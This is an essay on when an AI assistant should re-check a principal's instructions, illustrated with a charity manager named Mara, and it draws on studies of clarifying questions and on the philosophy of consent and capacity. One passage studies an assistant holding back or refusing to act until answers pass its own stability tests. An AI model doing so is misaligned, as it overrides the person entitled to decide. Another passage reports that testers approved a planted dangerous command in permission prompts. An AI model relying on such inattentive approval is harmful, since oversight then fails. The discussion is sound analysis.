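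An assistant can keep its answers short without leaving out what matters. In one of Cahyono's remedies, the model first listed the essential points without seeing its notes about the user, then wrote a short answer that had to include them. In a test where the user also asked for simplicity, this cut Gemini's share of incomplete answers from 68% to 44%. An instruction to include everything important and disclose any omitted details reduced that share only to 58%, although the model then usually disclosed that something was missing.

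Suppose Mara told her assistant in March to "keep it short", meaning its messages about the volunteer rota. In October she asks what the lease would commit her to, and it gives her the rent and the start date but leaves out the £12,000 exit fee. She won't complain, because she doesn't know the fee exists.

The assistant should store each answer with the question that prompted it, the date, whether Mara said it or the assistant inferred it, and what it covers. "Keep it short" would then apply to rota messages and lapse when the rota was finished. "Reach more" would lapse when the charity had spent the bequest, or earlier if the trustees met or the landlord changed the rent. A fixed time limit would also help, but it is cruder. A 12-month limit would still have let the March answer affect the October reply, while a one-week limit would have the assistant asking about the rota every Monday.

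When an answer expires, the assistant should stop using it and ask again if the matter comes up. It shouldn't reverse what it did while the answer was current, just as withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. Some answers shouldn't expire. If Mara has told the assistant never to share the families' addresses, that instruction should stay in force until she lifts it, because otherwise the families would be exposed if she didn't renew it.

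## What the checks cost and when they are worth it

If Mara's assistant ran every check on every answer, it would soon take up more of her time than it saved. Each question takes time to answer and interrupts whatever she was doing. A delayed check also holds up the work that depends on her answer. Repeated questions may irritate her or make her doubt a sound answer, and the more she gets, the less carefully she is likely to read the next one.

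Some of these drawbacks are easy to overlook. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that people who were interrupted finished their main task sooner and did it just as well, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. Someone who looked only at their work would have missed this strain. Evidence on induced doubt is harder to find, although such doubt may be the most serious drawback of an assistant that keeps asking people whether they meant what they said.

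### How many questions people will answer

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, used a shopping game to measure people's patience with questions. Each participant read about a product, then answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions from a search system trying to find it. In one version, the system replaced wrong answers with the correct ones, and 53 people answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, with a median of 7. In the other, the system used the answers as given, and 48 people answered an average of 21, with a median of 14. A typical answer took four or five seconds.

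The second group had to answer more questions because their mistakes had sent the search off course, not because they were more patient. In that group, 34% said they stopped because they were tired of answering, compared with 14% in the first group, and only 38% said they stopped because they had found the product, compared with 77%. The average of 21 therefore partly measures how long people will put up with a system that isn't working.

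*Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a similar test in which people answered an average of 15 questions, and 71.4% said they were willing to answer 10 to 20. Saracay and colleagues used earlier estimates of this kind to justify capping their shopping models at 20 clarifying questions.

These figures are probably too generous for an assistant like Mara's. Zou's participants were paid workers with nothing else to do, and they could see the results improve as they answered. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 participants tried to get an AI model to reproduce a picture and could stop answering its questions whenever they liked. They answered a median of three questions per picture, far fewer than Zou's participants did. The questions were more open than Zou's and took more effort to answer,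 as most questions about a bequest would.

None of these experiments asked the same question twice to see whether the answer would change, and people may have less patience for repeated questions. But Zou and colleagues found that 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the product description participants had just read. Some of the changes an assistant finds when it asks again will be slips like these.

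### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval.

Most of the commands were presumably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

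The company published these figures to support its own product change, which replaced most of the prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who get through 50 prompts may click faster than others from the start.

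Permission prompts also differ from questions about aims. To answer a prompt, users must judge whether a command is safe, which takes technical knowledge, and the right answer is nearly always yes. "Do you want to reach more families?" has no obvious answer, and Mara is best placed to give one. Users rejected 39% of plans, which is a closer comparison and suggests that people do read questions about what the assistant will do for them. But plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

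Zou and colleagues found no similar decline, as their participants gave about the same share of wrong answers late in a conversation as at the beginning. A plausible explanation is that each answer in the shopping game changed the products on the screen, whereas approving another routine command changed nothing the user could see. If that's right, an assistant will lose Mara's attention fastest by asking questions she always answers yes. "Are you sure?" is one such question, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants confirmed their choices more than 98% of the time.

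People can also turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for one broad class of commands or used a mode that skips the prompts altogether. If an assistant checks Mara's answers about stationery, she could easily turn the checks off before it can check her answer about the lease.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Several groups have tried to make assistants decide whether a question is worth asking. Most start from the *value of information*, a concept from decision theory, which is how much better a person can expect to do by finding something out before acting.

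Suppose Mara asks her assistant to book a van for the 14th without saying what size. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she needs the large one, and swapping the wrong van would cost £50. If it books the large van without asking, the expected loss is 40% of £50, or £20. Her answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth asking if the time and trouble of answering are worth less than £20 to her. If the assistant were 99% sure, the question would be worth only 50p.

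In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation before each question. The model estimated how likely each possible intention was, predicted how the user might reply to possible questions, and asked the most valuable one if its value exceeded a set cost. The tasks included guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. The models asked more questions about the disease because a correct diagnosis was worth more.

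The value-of-information method matched or beat the best of the simpler strategies in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers had tuned those strategies to each task. Both failures came at the largest penalties for asking questions. At the very largest, the method scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0, because the models asked questions that weren't worth the penalty. An assistant that overestimates the value of its questions could burden Mara in the same way.

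*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. Its assistant compares the expected value of asking with that of acting, including anything it would learn from a correction. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples from other users to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards. Mara's assistant should likewise ask less when it can undo its actions, since a mistake then does her less harm.

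Pranav and colleagues trained a small language model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the whole description. The model earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final version of the description. With one question for each missing detail, it recovered 78% of them after training, compared with 28% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

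The improvement carried over to real people, though it was smaller. The 76 participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the original, and the trained model's pictures were closer to the target. Rounds took an average of 440 seconds with the trained model and 534 with the original. But the trained model's rounds had longer questions and answers, with 267 words exchanged per round instead of 195. Pranav and colleagues therefore don't claim the trained model was less tiring to use.

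### The questions that tire people

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) showed that counting questions is a poor way to measure how much they burden users. It gave an assistant a penalty of one point for each question, plus up to one point if the question was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model scored the questions. To test the scores, two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of each pair. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher penalty to be more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgments barely better than chance, while whether the questions were worth asking predicted them almost as well as the full penalty. Because the annotators only read the conversations, they may have missed some of the irritation of being interrupted.

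Zhang and colleagues also limited eight models to one, two or three questions on simulated customer-service tasks. The models kept between 86% and 94% of the score they had achieved with no limit, but they could get much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49% of the improvement that came from asking questions when limited to one, and 80% when limited to three.

Some models used their questions much better than others. In one set of telecoms problems, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

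In their least burdensome design, the assistant checked each planned question against a record of what the user had already said, and dropped the question if the record contained the answer. This reduced the burden on the user by another 13%. But it would also rule out every check that depends on asking again. Mara has already said "reach more", so the assistant would drop a second question about the bequest as a waste of her attention.

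Asking again would be a waste with a simulated user, whose preferences are fixed before the conversation starts and who would give the same answer every time. Pranav's participants came close to this, because the picture they wanted stayed on the screen while they answered. An assistant can therefore learn a lot from this research about asking a first question, but not about whether to ask again. To decide that, it needs to know how likely the answer is to change and whether the change would be an improvement.

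### What asking again is worth

A simple rule shows how these two things combine with the stakes. Let *c* be the probability that asking again changes the answer, and *r* the probability that the later answer is the better one if it does. Acting on the worse answer costs *L*. If the assistant follows the later answer, it gains *L* when that answer is better and loses *L* when it is worse. The expected gain is

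*c*(*rL* − (1 − *r*)*L*) = *c*(2*r* − 1)*L*.

The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose *c* is 0.14, which is within the range researchers have observed for repeated choices about kidney patients, and *r* is 0.7. Before subtracting the cost of Mara's time, asking again is worth £112 if acting on the worse answer would cost £2,000, and £1.12 if it would cost £20. If it costs her £5 to stop what she's doing, think about the question and get back to work, asking again is worthwhile only when *L* is above about £89.

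When *r* is 0.5, the expected gain is zero, however much is at stake. Asking again is therefore worthwhile only if there is some reason to trust the later answer more. For example, Mara might have slept on it, read the terms of the lease, or visited a family. If the assistant just repeats the question an hour later, a new answer is no more likely to be right than the old one.

Asking again can also do harm by inducing doubt. If Mara is tired, or thinks the assistant is hinting that she chose badly, she may replace a good answer with a worse one. If *r* is 0.4, asking again about the £2,000 decision would cost her £56 on average. Nobody has measured *r* for decisions like Mara's. Doing so would require following people long enough to see which answer served them better.

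The rule assumes that the assistant has to act on one answer or the other, but when the answers conflict it can often do something safer. Suppose the two wordings of a question about the lease produce different answers 15% of the time, neither answer is more likely to be right, and signing wrongly would cost £12,000. Following the second answer would gain nothing. But the assistant could respond to a conflict by arranging a month in a borrowed hall for £300, after which Mara can see which plan is better. Each conflict would then cost £300 instead of an expected £6,000, so asking again is worth 15% of £5,700, or £855.

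Asking again is most useful when the assistant has a cautious option to fall back on. Without one, it should ask again only when it has reason to expect a better answer.

### Asking before the work depends on the answer

A good question can still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI models tasks with a piece of information missing, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. They used 84 tasks and ran them more than 6,000 times in all. The clearest results came from tasks that required models to use various software tools:

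| When the model got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The percentages show how often a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. A missing goal meant the model hadn't been told what to produce, and a missing input meant it hadn't been told which data to use. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an assistant can ask about inputs until about halfway through, but in these figures most of that benefit had also gone by 30% of the way through. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than how quickly information about the goal lost its value as it was delayed.

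The tested models, which newer ones have since replaced, were poor at choosing when to ask. In 300 further sessions where they could ask questions on their own initiative, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A check that depends on waiting can come too late to prevent wasted work. "Reach more" is an answer about the goal, and if the assistant spends four days building everything around it, most of the work will be done before Friday's question. The assistant could largely avoid this problem by working on both plans equally during the wait. It should also show Mara its plan on Monday, when correcting a misunderstanding would take almost no work.

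### Which check suits which decision

An assistant can choose a check by working out what each part of the rule depends on. The stakes and the difficulty of undoing the action determine *L*. If the assistant can restore everything, *L* is only the trouble of doing so. The chance that the answer is unsettled determines *c*, and *r* depends on whether the check addresses what might be wrong with the answer.

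The figures below compare four checks on that basis. They are invented, though the first is close to how often people took back an answer in the kidney experiments.

| Check | Chance that it changes the answer | Chance that the new answer is better | Worth when *L* is £20 | Worth when *L* is £12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", asked at once | 2% | 95% | £0.36 | £216 |
| The same question in other words | 15% | 50% | £0 | £0 |
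| The same question four days later | 14% | 70% | £1.12 | £672 |
| A preview of the consequences | 10% | 90% | £1.60 | £960 |

Asking people to confirm an answer immediately rarely changes it, but when it does, the change usually corrects a slip. A preview works well because people who change their answer after learning something usually improve it. Rewording the question is not useful by itself, as explained above, so the assistant should do it only if it has a plan for handling conflicting answers.

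The values of the checks can't simply be added together. If a preview has already corrected Mara's idea of the lease, the delayed question can no longer reveal that mistake, so each further check is worth less than the table suggests.

To judge how likely an answer is to be unsettled, the assistant has to rely on clues. An answer is more likely to be settled if Mara raised the subject herself, if her trustees have voted on it, or if she has already made plans that depend on it. It is less likely to be settled if she had never considered the question, picked from two options the assistant gave her, or seemed to find them about equally good. These clues combine with the difficulty of undoing the action as follows:

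| | Answer probably settled | Answer probably unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Act and report it | Act and report it, and offer the other option |
| Hard to undo | Show what will happen, then ask once | Show what will happen, raise one objection, then ask again after a delay |

If Mara can't answer, none of these checks will help, because there is no answer to test. Saracay and colleagues found that 44% of their participants needed examples for some features of a sweater and explanations for others. The assistant should offer her whichever she needs before asking again.

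The draft budget belongs in the top row. "Reach more" was almost certainly unsettled, but if it was wrong, the assistant only has to restore the old budget and Mara loses perhaps £20 worth of time. At those stakes, no check in the table is worth more than £1.60 to her. The assistant should redraft the budget, tell her it has done so, and offer to prepare one for fuller parcels instead.

The lease belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, because the same unsettled answer could now cost the charity £12,000. On Monday the assistant should show her both plans side by side, ask her how long the lease would bind the charity, and give her the best objection to the plan she prefers. On Friday it should ask the original question again. These checks might take her ten minutes in total.

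The wait costs more than the questions do. At £100 a day, as in the earlier example, a four-day wait would cost the charity £400, leaving £272 of the delayed question's £672 value. The earlier example made waiting look better because it assumed that Mara's later answer would always be right. If she were less likely to change her mind, say because the trustees had already approved the expansion, *c* might fall to 0.05. The delayed question would then be worth £240, less than the cost of the wait, so the assistant should skip it. The preview would still be worth showing because it requires no wait.

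The preview should also come before the delay, because the delay tests only the answer Mara gives at its start. If she learned on Friday that the lease lasted three years, her answer would be new again, and the assistant would have learned very little from the four-day wait.

These checks will work on the lease only if the assistant has been sparing with its other questions. It can judge from her replies whether it has asked too many. If she said yes to each of the last 30 within a couple of seconds, another quick yes is weak evidence that she has read this one, and the assistant should ask fewer small questions before it brings her the lease.

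## Whether an answer must be stable to have authority

The checks are worth running only if their results should affect what the assistant does. An argument that they should goes like this:

1. An assistant should act only on what its principal really wants.
2. People who really want something will say so in every equivalent framing, at different times and after reflection.
3. Answers that people make up under questioning often change when the question comes round again.
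4. So an assistant should not treat an unstable answer as authoritative.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises. The third only explains why the problem comes up so often.

The premise about answers made up on the spot does not always hold. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study must have formed their answers about the invented patients when asked, yet they seldom changed them unless the two patients were closely matched.

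Whether the second premise is true depends on what "really wants" means. If it means whatever a person would say under every test, the premise is true by definition, but it is hard to see why an assistant should act on nothing else. If it means what a person cares about, the premise is false. Mara cares about both the families on the waiting list and the families she already serves, and her answer may depend on which group she has in mind.

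The first premise has a more basic fault, which is that it treats Mara's answer only as evidence.

### What an instruction adds to the evidence

Suppose the van hire firm has a blue van and a white one that are otherwise identical. The assistant asks which to book, and Mara says "blue". Her answer is almost no evidence of what she wants, since she might have said "white" if the assistant had mentioned it first. But before she answered, the assistant could have booked either van, and now booking the white one would disobey her.

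Philosophers call the ability to change what people may or must do in this way a *normative power*. Joseph Raz, in *Normative Powers (revised)* (2019), analyses it as the ability to change a normative condition, such as an obligation or a permission. *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) distinguishes using such a power from merely giving someone a reason. A landlord who raises the rent changes the facts Mara has to weigh, and so gives her a reason to look elsewhere. When Mara tells her assistant not to sign, she forbids it to do so, though nothing about the premises has changed.

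According to Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, Raz held that such changes come about "normatively" rather than "causally". Pruss suggests this could mean that, in the right circumstances, saying "I promise" is part of what being obliged consists in, rather than something that causes the obligation the way pushing a ball causes it to roll.

Evidence comes in degrees, but an instruction is either binding or not. If Mara would say "blue" 55% of the time, the assistant has slight evidence that she prefers blue, but it isn't 55% obliged to book the blue van. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* makes a similar point about patients. Their mental abilities vary by degree, but doctors need to know who has the final say, which nobody can "sort of" have.

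People can also lose directive authority while their words remain good evidence. When a patient can't make a medical decision, a relative or guardian makes it, but should still consider what the patient wants. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, even if they are too confused to make their own treatment decisions. She thinks their current values should usually count for more than instructions they wrote before they became ill.

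Chang (2020) observes in *Do We Have Normative Powers* that promising and consenting, two normative powers, seem to require people to communicate their will. *Normative powers without conventions* defends the common view that people exercising a normative power must communicate a suitable kind of intention. As stated, neither condition requires a preference that existed beforehand or will last.

These conditions do cast doubt on Mara's "reach more", but for a different reason. On Raz's definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, people consent by doing something in the belief that it will change another person's normative situation. Mara thought she was answering a question about the charity's priorities. If she didn't realise that her answer might let the assistant sign a lease, she didn't give it permission to sign, however often she repeated the answer.

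Instability may still matter indirectly, because Raz justifies normative powers by the values they serve. Mara's power to instruct her assistant is useful because it lets her run the charity without doing everything herself. It would be much less useful if her instructions counted only when she could prove that they reflected a settled preference. But it would serve her badly if two careless words could bind the charity for three years. The value of the power is therefore a reason to have some safeguards for large commitments.

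Some philosophers doubt that people have any such powers by nature, and *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* (Murphy 2025) argues that they don't. If Murphy is right, Mara's authority must come from something more ordinary, such as charity law, the job her trustees gave her, and the terms on which the assistant works for her. These would still oblige the assistant to book the blue van.

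### Picking between equal options

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined cases like the two vans. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when their preferences between the options determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and so have no reason to take one option over the other. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones. The guest takes one because she would rather have a sweet than go without, although Leibniz had claimed that nobody can choose between absolutely indifferent things, since a choice needs a reason.

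Stone concludes in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Mara needs a reason to book a van, but not to book the blue one. A stability test would look for a preference she doesn't have. If she picked at random each time, an assistant that required three matching answers in a row would have to ask her seven times on average, and the van it ended up with would be no better than the first one she named.

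The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities describes a related problem called Fredkin's paradox, in which people spend the most time choosing between options that are almost equally good. An assistant that kept asking until Mara's answers agreed would make this worse.

Ullmann-Margalit thought it unfair to treat picking as something people do only in small decisions. Mara might find the lease and the fuller parcels exactly equal. To check, her assistant could ask what she would do if a supermarket added a £200 voucher to the parcels plan. Someone indifferent would then prefer the parcels. If Mara were still torn, the plans would be hard to compare rather than equal.

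Chang is particularly interested in options like these, where no single scale can measure how much each reason matters. On her view, people who face a hard choice can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason they didn't have before. In a discussion of her work on the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* page, one contributor suggests that people may also be able to do this when the options are exactly equal.

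If Chang is right, Mara could waver for a month and then commit the charity to wider reach, and the earlier wavering wouldn't count against her decision. The assistant should give more weight to whether she stands by the decision afterwards. Testing her beforehand would only show that the reasons hadn't settled the matter, and she could have told the assistant that herself.

### Consent that other words would not have obtained

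Valid consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person. Medical ethicists disagree about whether consent is valid when the patient would have refused if the request had been worded differently.

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang compares framing to ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are injured, even if knowing would have put them off. They can also validly buy it after hearing that 90% of riders are satisfied, even if they would have refused on hearing that 10% are dissatisfied.

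Chwang thinks surgery is different. He suggests that doctors have to inform patients about risks because medical decisions usually have higher stakes, and because patients can't easily find out what doctors know. He thinks doctors also have to deal with framing for the same two reasons. Ideally, the patient would still have consented however the doctor had described the operation. Since nobody can try every description, he asks doctors to eliminate only the most important framing effects, and allows that an honest attempt may be enough.

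*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* rejects this view. In one of its examples, a salesman truthfully says that 90% of his couches last over five years, because he knows that mentioning the other 10% would make the customer less likely to buy. Nobody has coerced or deceived the customer, so the sale is valid. Doctors owe their patients more than salesmen owe their customers, but on the paper's account, a doctor who fails in that duty commits a separate wrong without invalidating the patient's consent. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* also denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice between equivalent framings is enough to invalidate consent.

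The couch example applies well to the van, but the lease is closer to Chwang's surgery. The lease could cost the charity £12,000, and the assistant knows how else it could have worded the question, whereas Mara sees only the wording it used. Even so, if her answer fails Chwang's test, the assistant has a reason to remove the framing effect and ask again, but not to decide for her. Chwang suggests explaining the effect to patients, and cites a study in which it disappeared when people listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* expresses much more doubt that such methods work.

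The same paper argues that doctors have to use some wording, so they should use the wording that steers patients towards what they want. This is plausible if a patient clearly wants to live and an operation would save him. The argument doesn't help Mara's assistant, which asked about the bequest because it didn't know what she wanted.

The philosopher Jason Hanna goes further than Chwang. He thinks framing effects invalidate consent, and he tentatively concludes that consent never has moral force of its own. Accepting this would not free an assistant to do whatever it thought best for the charity. Suppose Mara approved the lease only because of how the assistant described it. If her approval is invalid, the assistant has no permission to sign the lease or to spend the money on parcels instead.

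### A sincere change of mind

If Mara says "reach more" on Monday, visits a household on Wednesday and says "fuller parcels" on Thursday, her answers aren't stable over time, but each could be a sound instruction when she gives it. Withdrawing Monday's instruction doesn't show that it never had authority, just as repealing a law doesn't show that it was never a law.

If an instruction had to last before it counted, the assistant couldn't know on Monday whether Mara's instruction that day was valid, because that would depend on what she said on Thursday.

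People normally expect their latest answer to replace earlier ones. The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* describes consent to sex as something people must keep giving and can withdraw at any time, even if they first gave it freely. The right to withdraw doesn't depend on the new answer being wiser than the old one.

A later answer can be worse evidence of what someone wants than an earlier one. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's view that temptation often shifts people's judgement when it shouldn't, and that resolutions help them resist. Suppose Mara resolves not to spend the bequest on premises because she knows she falls in love with buildings. Then she sees a beautiful one and tells her assistant to prepare an offer. Her resolution may be the better guide to what she wants, but the assistant can't ignore her new request.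 It should remind her of the resolution and let her decide whether the building is an exception.

### Decisions that should stay closed

Bratman's view that people shouldn't reopen a settled question without a reason supports stability tests less than it first seems to. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, describes Bratman's norm as requiring intentions to be appropriately resistant to change. An intention can be stable in this sense because the person leaves the question closed, whereas the tests measure what happens when someone reopens it.

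Hinchman (2017) argues that forming an intention can make it rational to follow through later, even if the person would abandon the intention if they reconsidered it. If he is right, Mara could fail a test of reflection and still be rational in carrying out her plan.

Repeated questioning could therefore unsettle a good decision. Suppose Mara has decided on the lease after careful thought, but has a 14% chance of deciding the other way whenever she reconsiders the arguments. If her assistant reopened the question every Monday for five weeks, she would have a 53% chance of reversing her decision at least once, even though her reasons hadn't changed. Her earlier decision may not protect her once she deliberates again. Chang, citing Bratman, thinks the problems with treating intentions as reasons are insurmountable.

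By then Mara may have told her trustees, recruited volunteers and turned down another building. She needed a settled answer so that these people could rely on it, and every reversal makes them less likely to rely on the next answer.

The assistant can still ask twice. "Reach more" may not have expressed an intention, in which case there is nothing yet to unsettle. The assistant can also tell Mara on Monday that the question will stay open until Friday, so she doesn't build plans on her answer too soon. Once she has decided and started telling people, it should reopen the question only if something relevant has changed. For example, it should tell her that the rent has gone up, but it has no reason to ask every week whether she still wants to expand.

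### Sugden's case for choosing without coherent preferences

Economists often judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences. This is difficult if the preferences change with the wording of a question. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Robert Sugden proposes a standard based on the moral value of opportunity and responsibility, which doesn't require people's preferences to be coherent. A customer who buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, at the same prices, doesn't owe the shopkeeper an explanation. On Sugden's view, being able to buy either is in the customer's interest, whether or not his choices form a pattern.

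In *Opportunity, not Welfare*, Van Emmerick and Dold recommend a similar standard for judging laws, because behavioural research challenges the assumption that people's preferences stay the same under different legal arrangements. An assistant that made Mara prove her ranking was consistent before it acted would be like a shopkeeper who demanded a customer's reasons before selling him coffee.

The comparison works better for Mara's own shopping than for the bequest. If she buys a coat she dislikes, she is worse off, but signing the wrong lease harms mostly the families. The lease would also rule out other uses of the money, so an appeal to opportunity doesn't clearly favour signing quickly.

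Another problem is that Sugden's economic model relies on rational traders competing to profit from consumers who aren't rational. The resulting market satisfies his criterion, but Mara has only one assistant, and no rival is competing to offer her a better description of the lease. *Taking psychology seriously* describes Sugden's approach as a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it doesn't take enough from psychology. An extra option is of little use to Mara if she can't tell what it would commit her to.

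Sugden still gives a good reason to reject the second half of the argument for the tests. Mara doesn't have to choose consistently to have the right to choose. If her assistant should be more careful with the lease than with her coat, that is because the lease would affect the charity and the people it feeds.

### Whether the tests are paternalistic

An assistant that refuses to act until an answer passes its tests takes some of the decision away from its principal, because the assistant chooses the tests, writes the questions and judges whether the answers agree. Mara may already know she is torn and have decided to go ahead anyway. If the assistant then holds back for her own good, it is being paternalistic.

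*Decisional Capacity After Dark* (Appel, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient whose wishes might be temporary. A 55-year-old widow arrives at a hospital at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with severe chest pain. When she mentions somebody must feed her cat, an aide tells her she has more important things to think about. She is so upset that she refuses further tests and demands to leave, though she knows she could die. She might well agree to stay after an hour and an apology.

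Appel thinks that doctors can sometimes justify keeping such a patient overnight and asking again in the morning, but he worries that holding her against her will would distress her and might make her and her neighbours less willing to use hospitals. The delay would also postpone her treatment elsewhere if she still wanted to leave the next day. He would let competent patients leave at once when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, he would do the same if there was good reason to think the wish would last, such as a neighbour's account of the patient's values, a firm religious objection or an existing terminal illness.

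Mara's assistant can't lock her in a building, so its delays usually restrict her less. She loses little when it hesitates if she can ring the landlord and sign the lease herself, but if only the assistant can submit the paperwork and the offer expires at noon, she loses the lease if it waits any longer.

The objection is much weaker if Mara chose the tests. She might tell her assistant to ask her twice, a day apart, before it commits more than £5,000. The assistant would then be following her instructions by waiting. She could also exempt the lease from the rule in advance.

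The case is harder when Mara has the lease in front of her and tells the assistant to skip the second question. Appel mentions Ulysses pacts, in which patients who have capacity bind themselves for a later time when they will still have it, and notes that these pacts remain controversial. If Mara made the rule only as a reminder, the assistant should remind her why she made it and then do as she says. If she said that any change to the rule should take effect after a day, the assistant has better grounds for waiting, because she foresaw this request.

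### What doctors require of a patient's choice

The best reply to the paternalism objection comes from medicine, where doctors already require a patient's choice to be reasonably stable. For consent to be valid, the patient must have *capacity*, the ability to make the decision in question. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) lists four skills that make up capacity: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and using information rationally.

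Stability is part of the first skill. Appel quotes Appelbaum and Grisso as requiring patients to keep to their choices "long enough for them to be implemented". A doctor can check this by asking again a few minutes later. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, adds that frequent reversals may indicate a lack of capacity if a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. *Performing capacity evaluations* is stricter, treating a patient who vacillates or is inconsistent as lacking capacity.

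Appelbaum and Grisso's requirement is modest. A patient can meet it even if she would have given another answer had the question been worded differently, or would change her mind next month. Mara would almost certainly meet it on Monday afternoon.

Many doctors require a patient to show more decision-making ability as the risk of the choice rises. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this practice in *Deciding for Others* (1989), arguing that assessing capacity means balancing a patient's freedom against their welfare. A patient might therefore need more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that the point of finding someone competent is to let them make either choice.

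Another objection to the sliding scale is that a person's ability doesn't change with the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a student cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten. She is equally skilled whether failing would lose her a nice breakfast or a place at chef school. Defenders of the scale can accept this and still think it fair to require a higher chance of success when failure would do more harm.

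This supports more checks on the lease than on the van, but medicine also limits what doctors may do with their findings. Appelbaum says that only patients at the very bottom of the range of ability should count as incompetent, and that patients have a right to make "unreasonable" choices. His example is a 75-year-old woman who refuses amputation of a gangrenous leg because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Because her life is at stake, he would require her to perform fairly well on the four skills. She also appears depressed and increasingly confused, so he suggests considering a psychiatric consultation, but he says that neither condition rules out a competent decision. If she meets the required level, she may refuse the amputation.

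Doctors should also, where possible, assess a patient at least twice before finding them incompetent, because mental states can fluctuate and losing the right to decide is serious. This repetition protects the patient's authority. Stability tests would instead require Mara to pass repeated checks before she could exercise an authority that nobody had reason to doubt.

People who judge capacity can be unreliable. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving doctors specific legal standards raised the score to 0.46. An assistant's judgement that Mara "doesn't really know what she wants" deserves at least as much suspicion.

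In one medical example, a constructed answer seems to lack authority for a reason other than its being constructed. Tony Hope and colleagues studied how people with anorexia describe their illness. A patient may feel strongly that she is fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin. When her doctor asks why she refuses treatment, she may say she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and colleagues think she constructs this preference to give the doctor a rational argument. The encyclopedia finds it plausible that such a patient lacks capacity, though it says that many problems remain. If she does, the cause seems to be a feeling that she can't resist and doesn't believe, rather than the constructed answer. That feeling would impair her decision just as much if she had given the same answer for years.

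### Other grounds of authority

If stability doesn't give Mara's answer its authority, other things must. Four candidates can each come apart from stability:

| Ground | A stable answer that lacks it | An unstable answer that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She approves the lease every week, thinking she can leave at any time | She knows the terms of both plans and keeps wavering |
| Voluntariness | She keeps saying yes because a donor has threatened her | She freely picks a van on a whim |
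| The right to decide | She never wavers, but only the trustees may approve leases | She often changes a volunteer rota that is hers to set |
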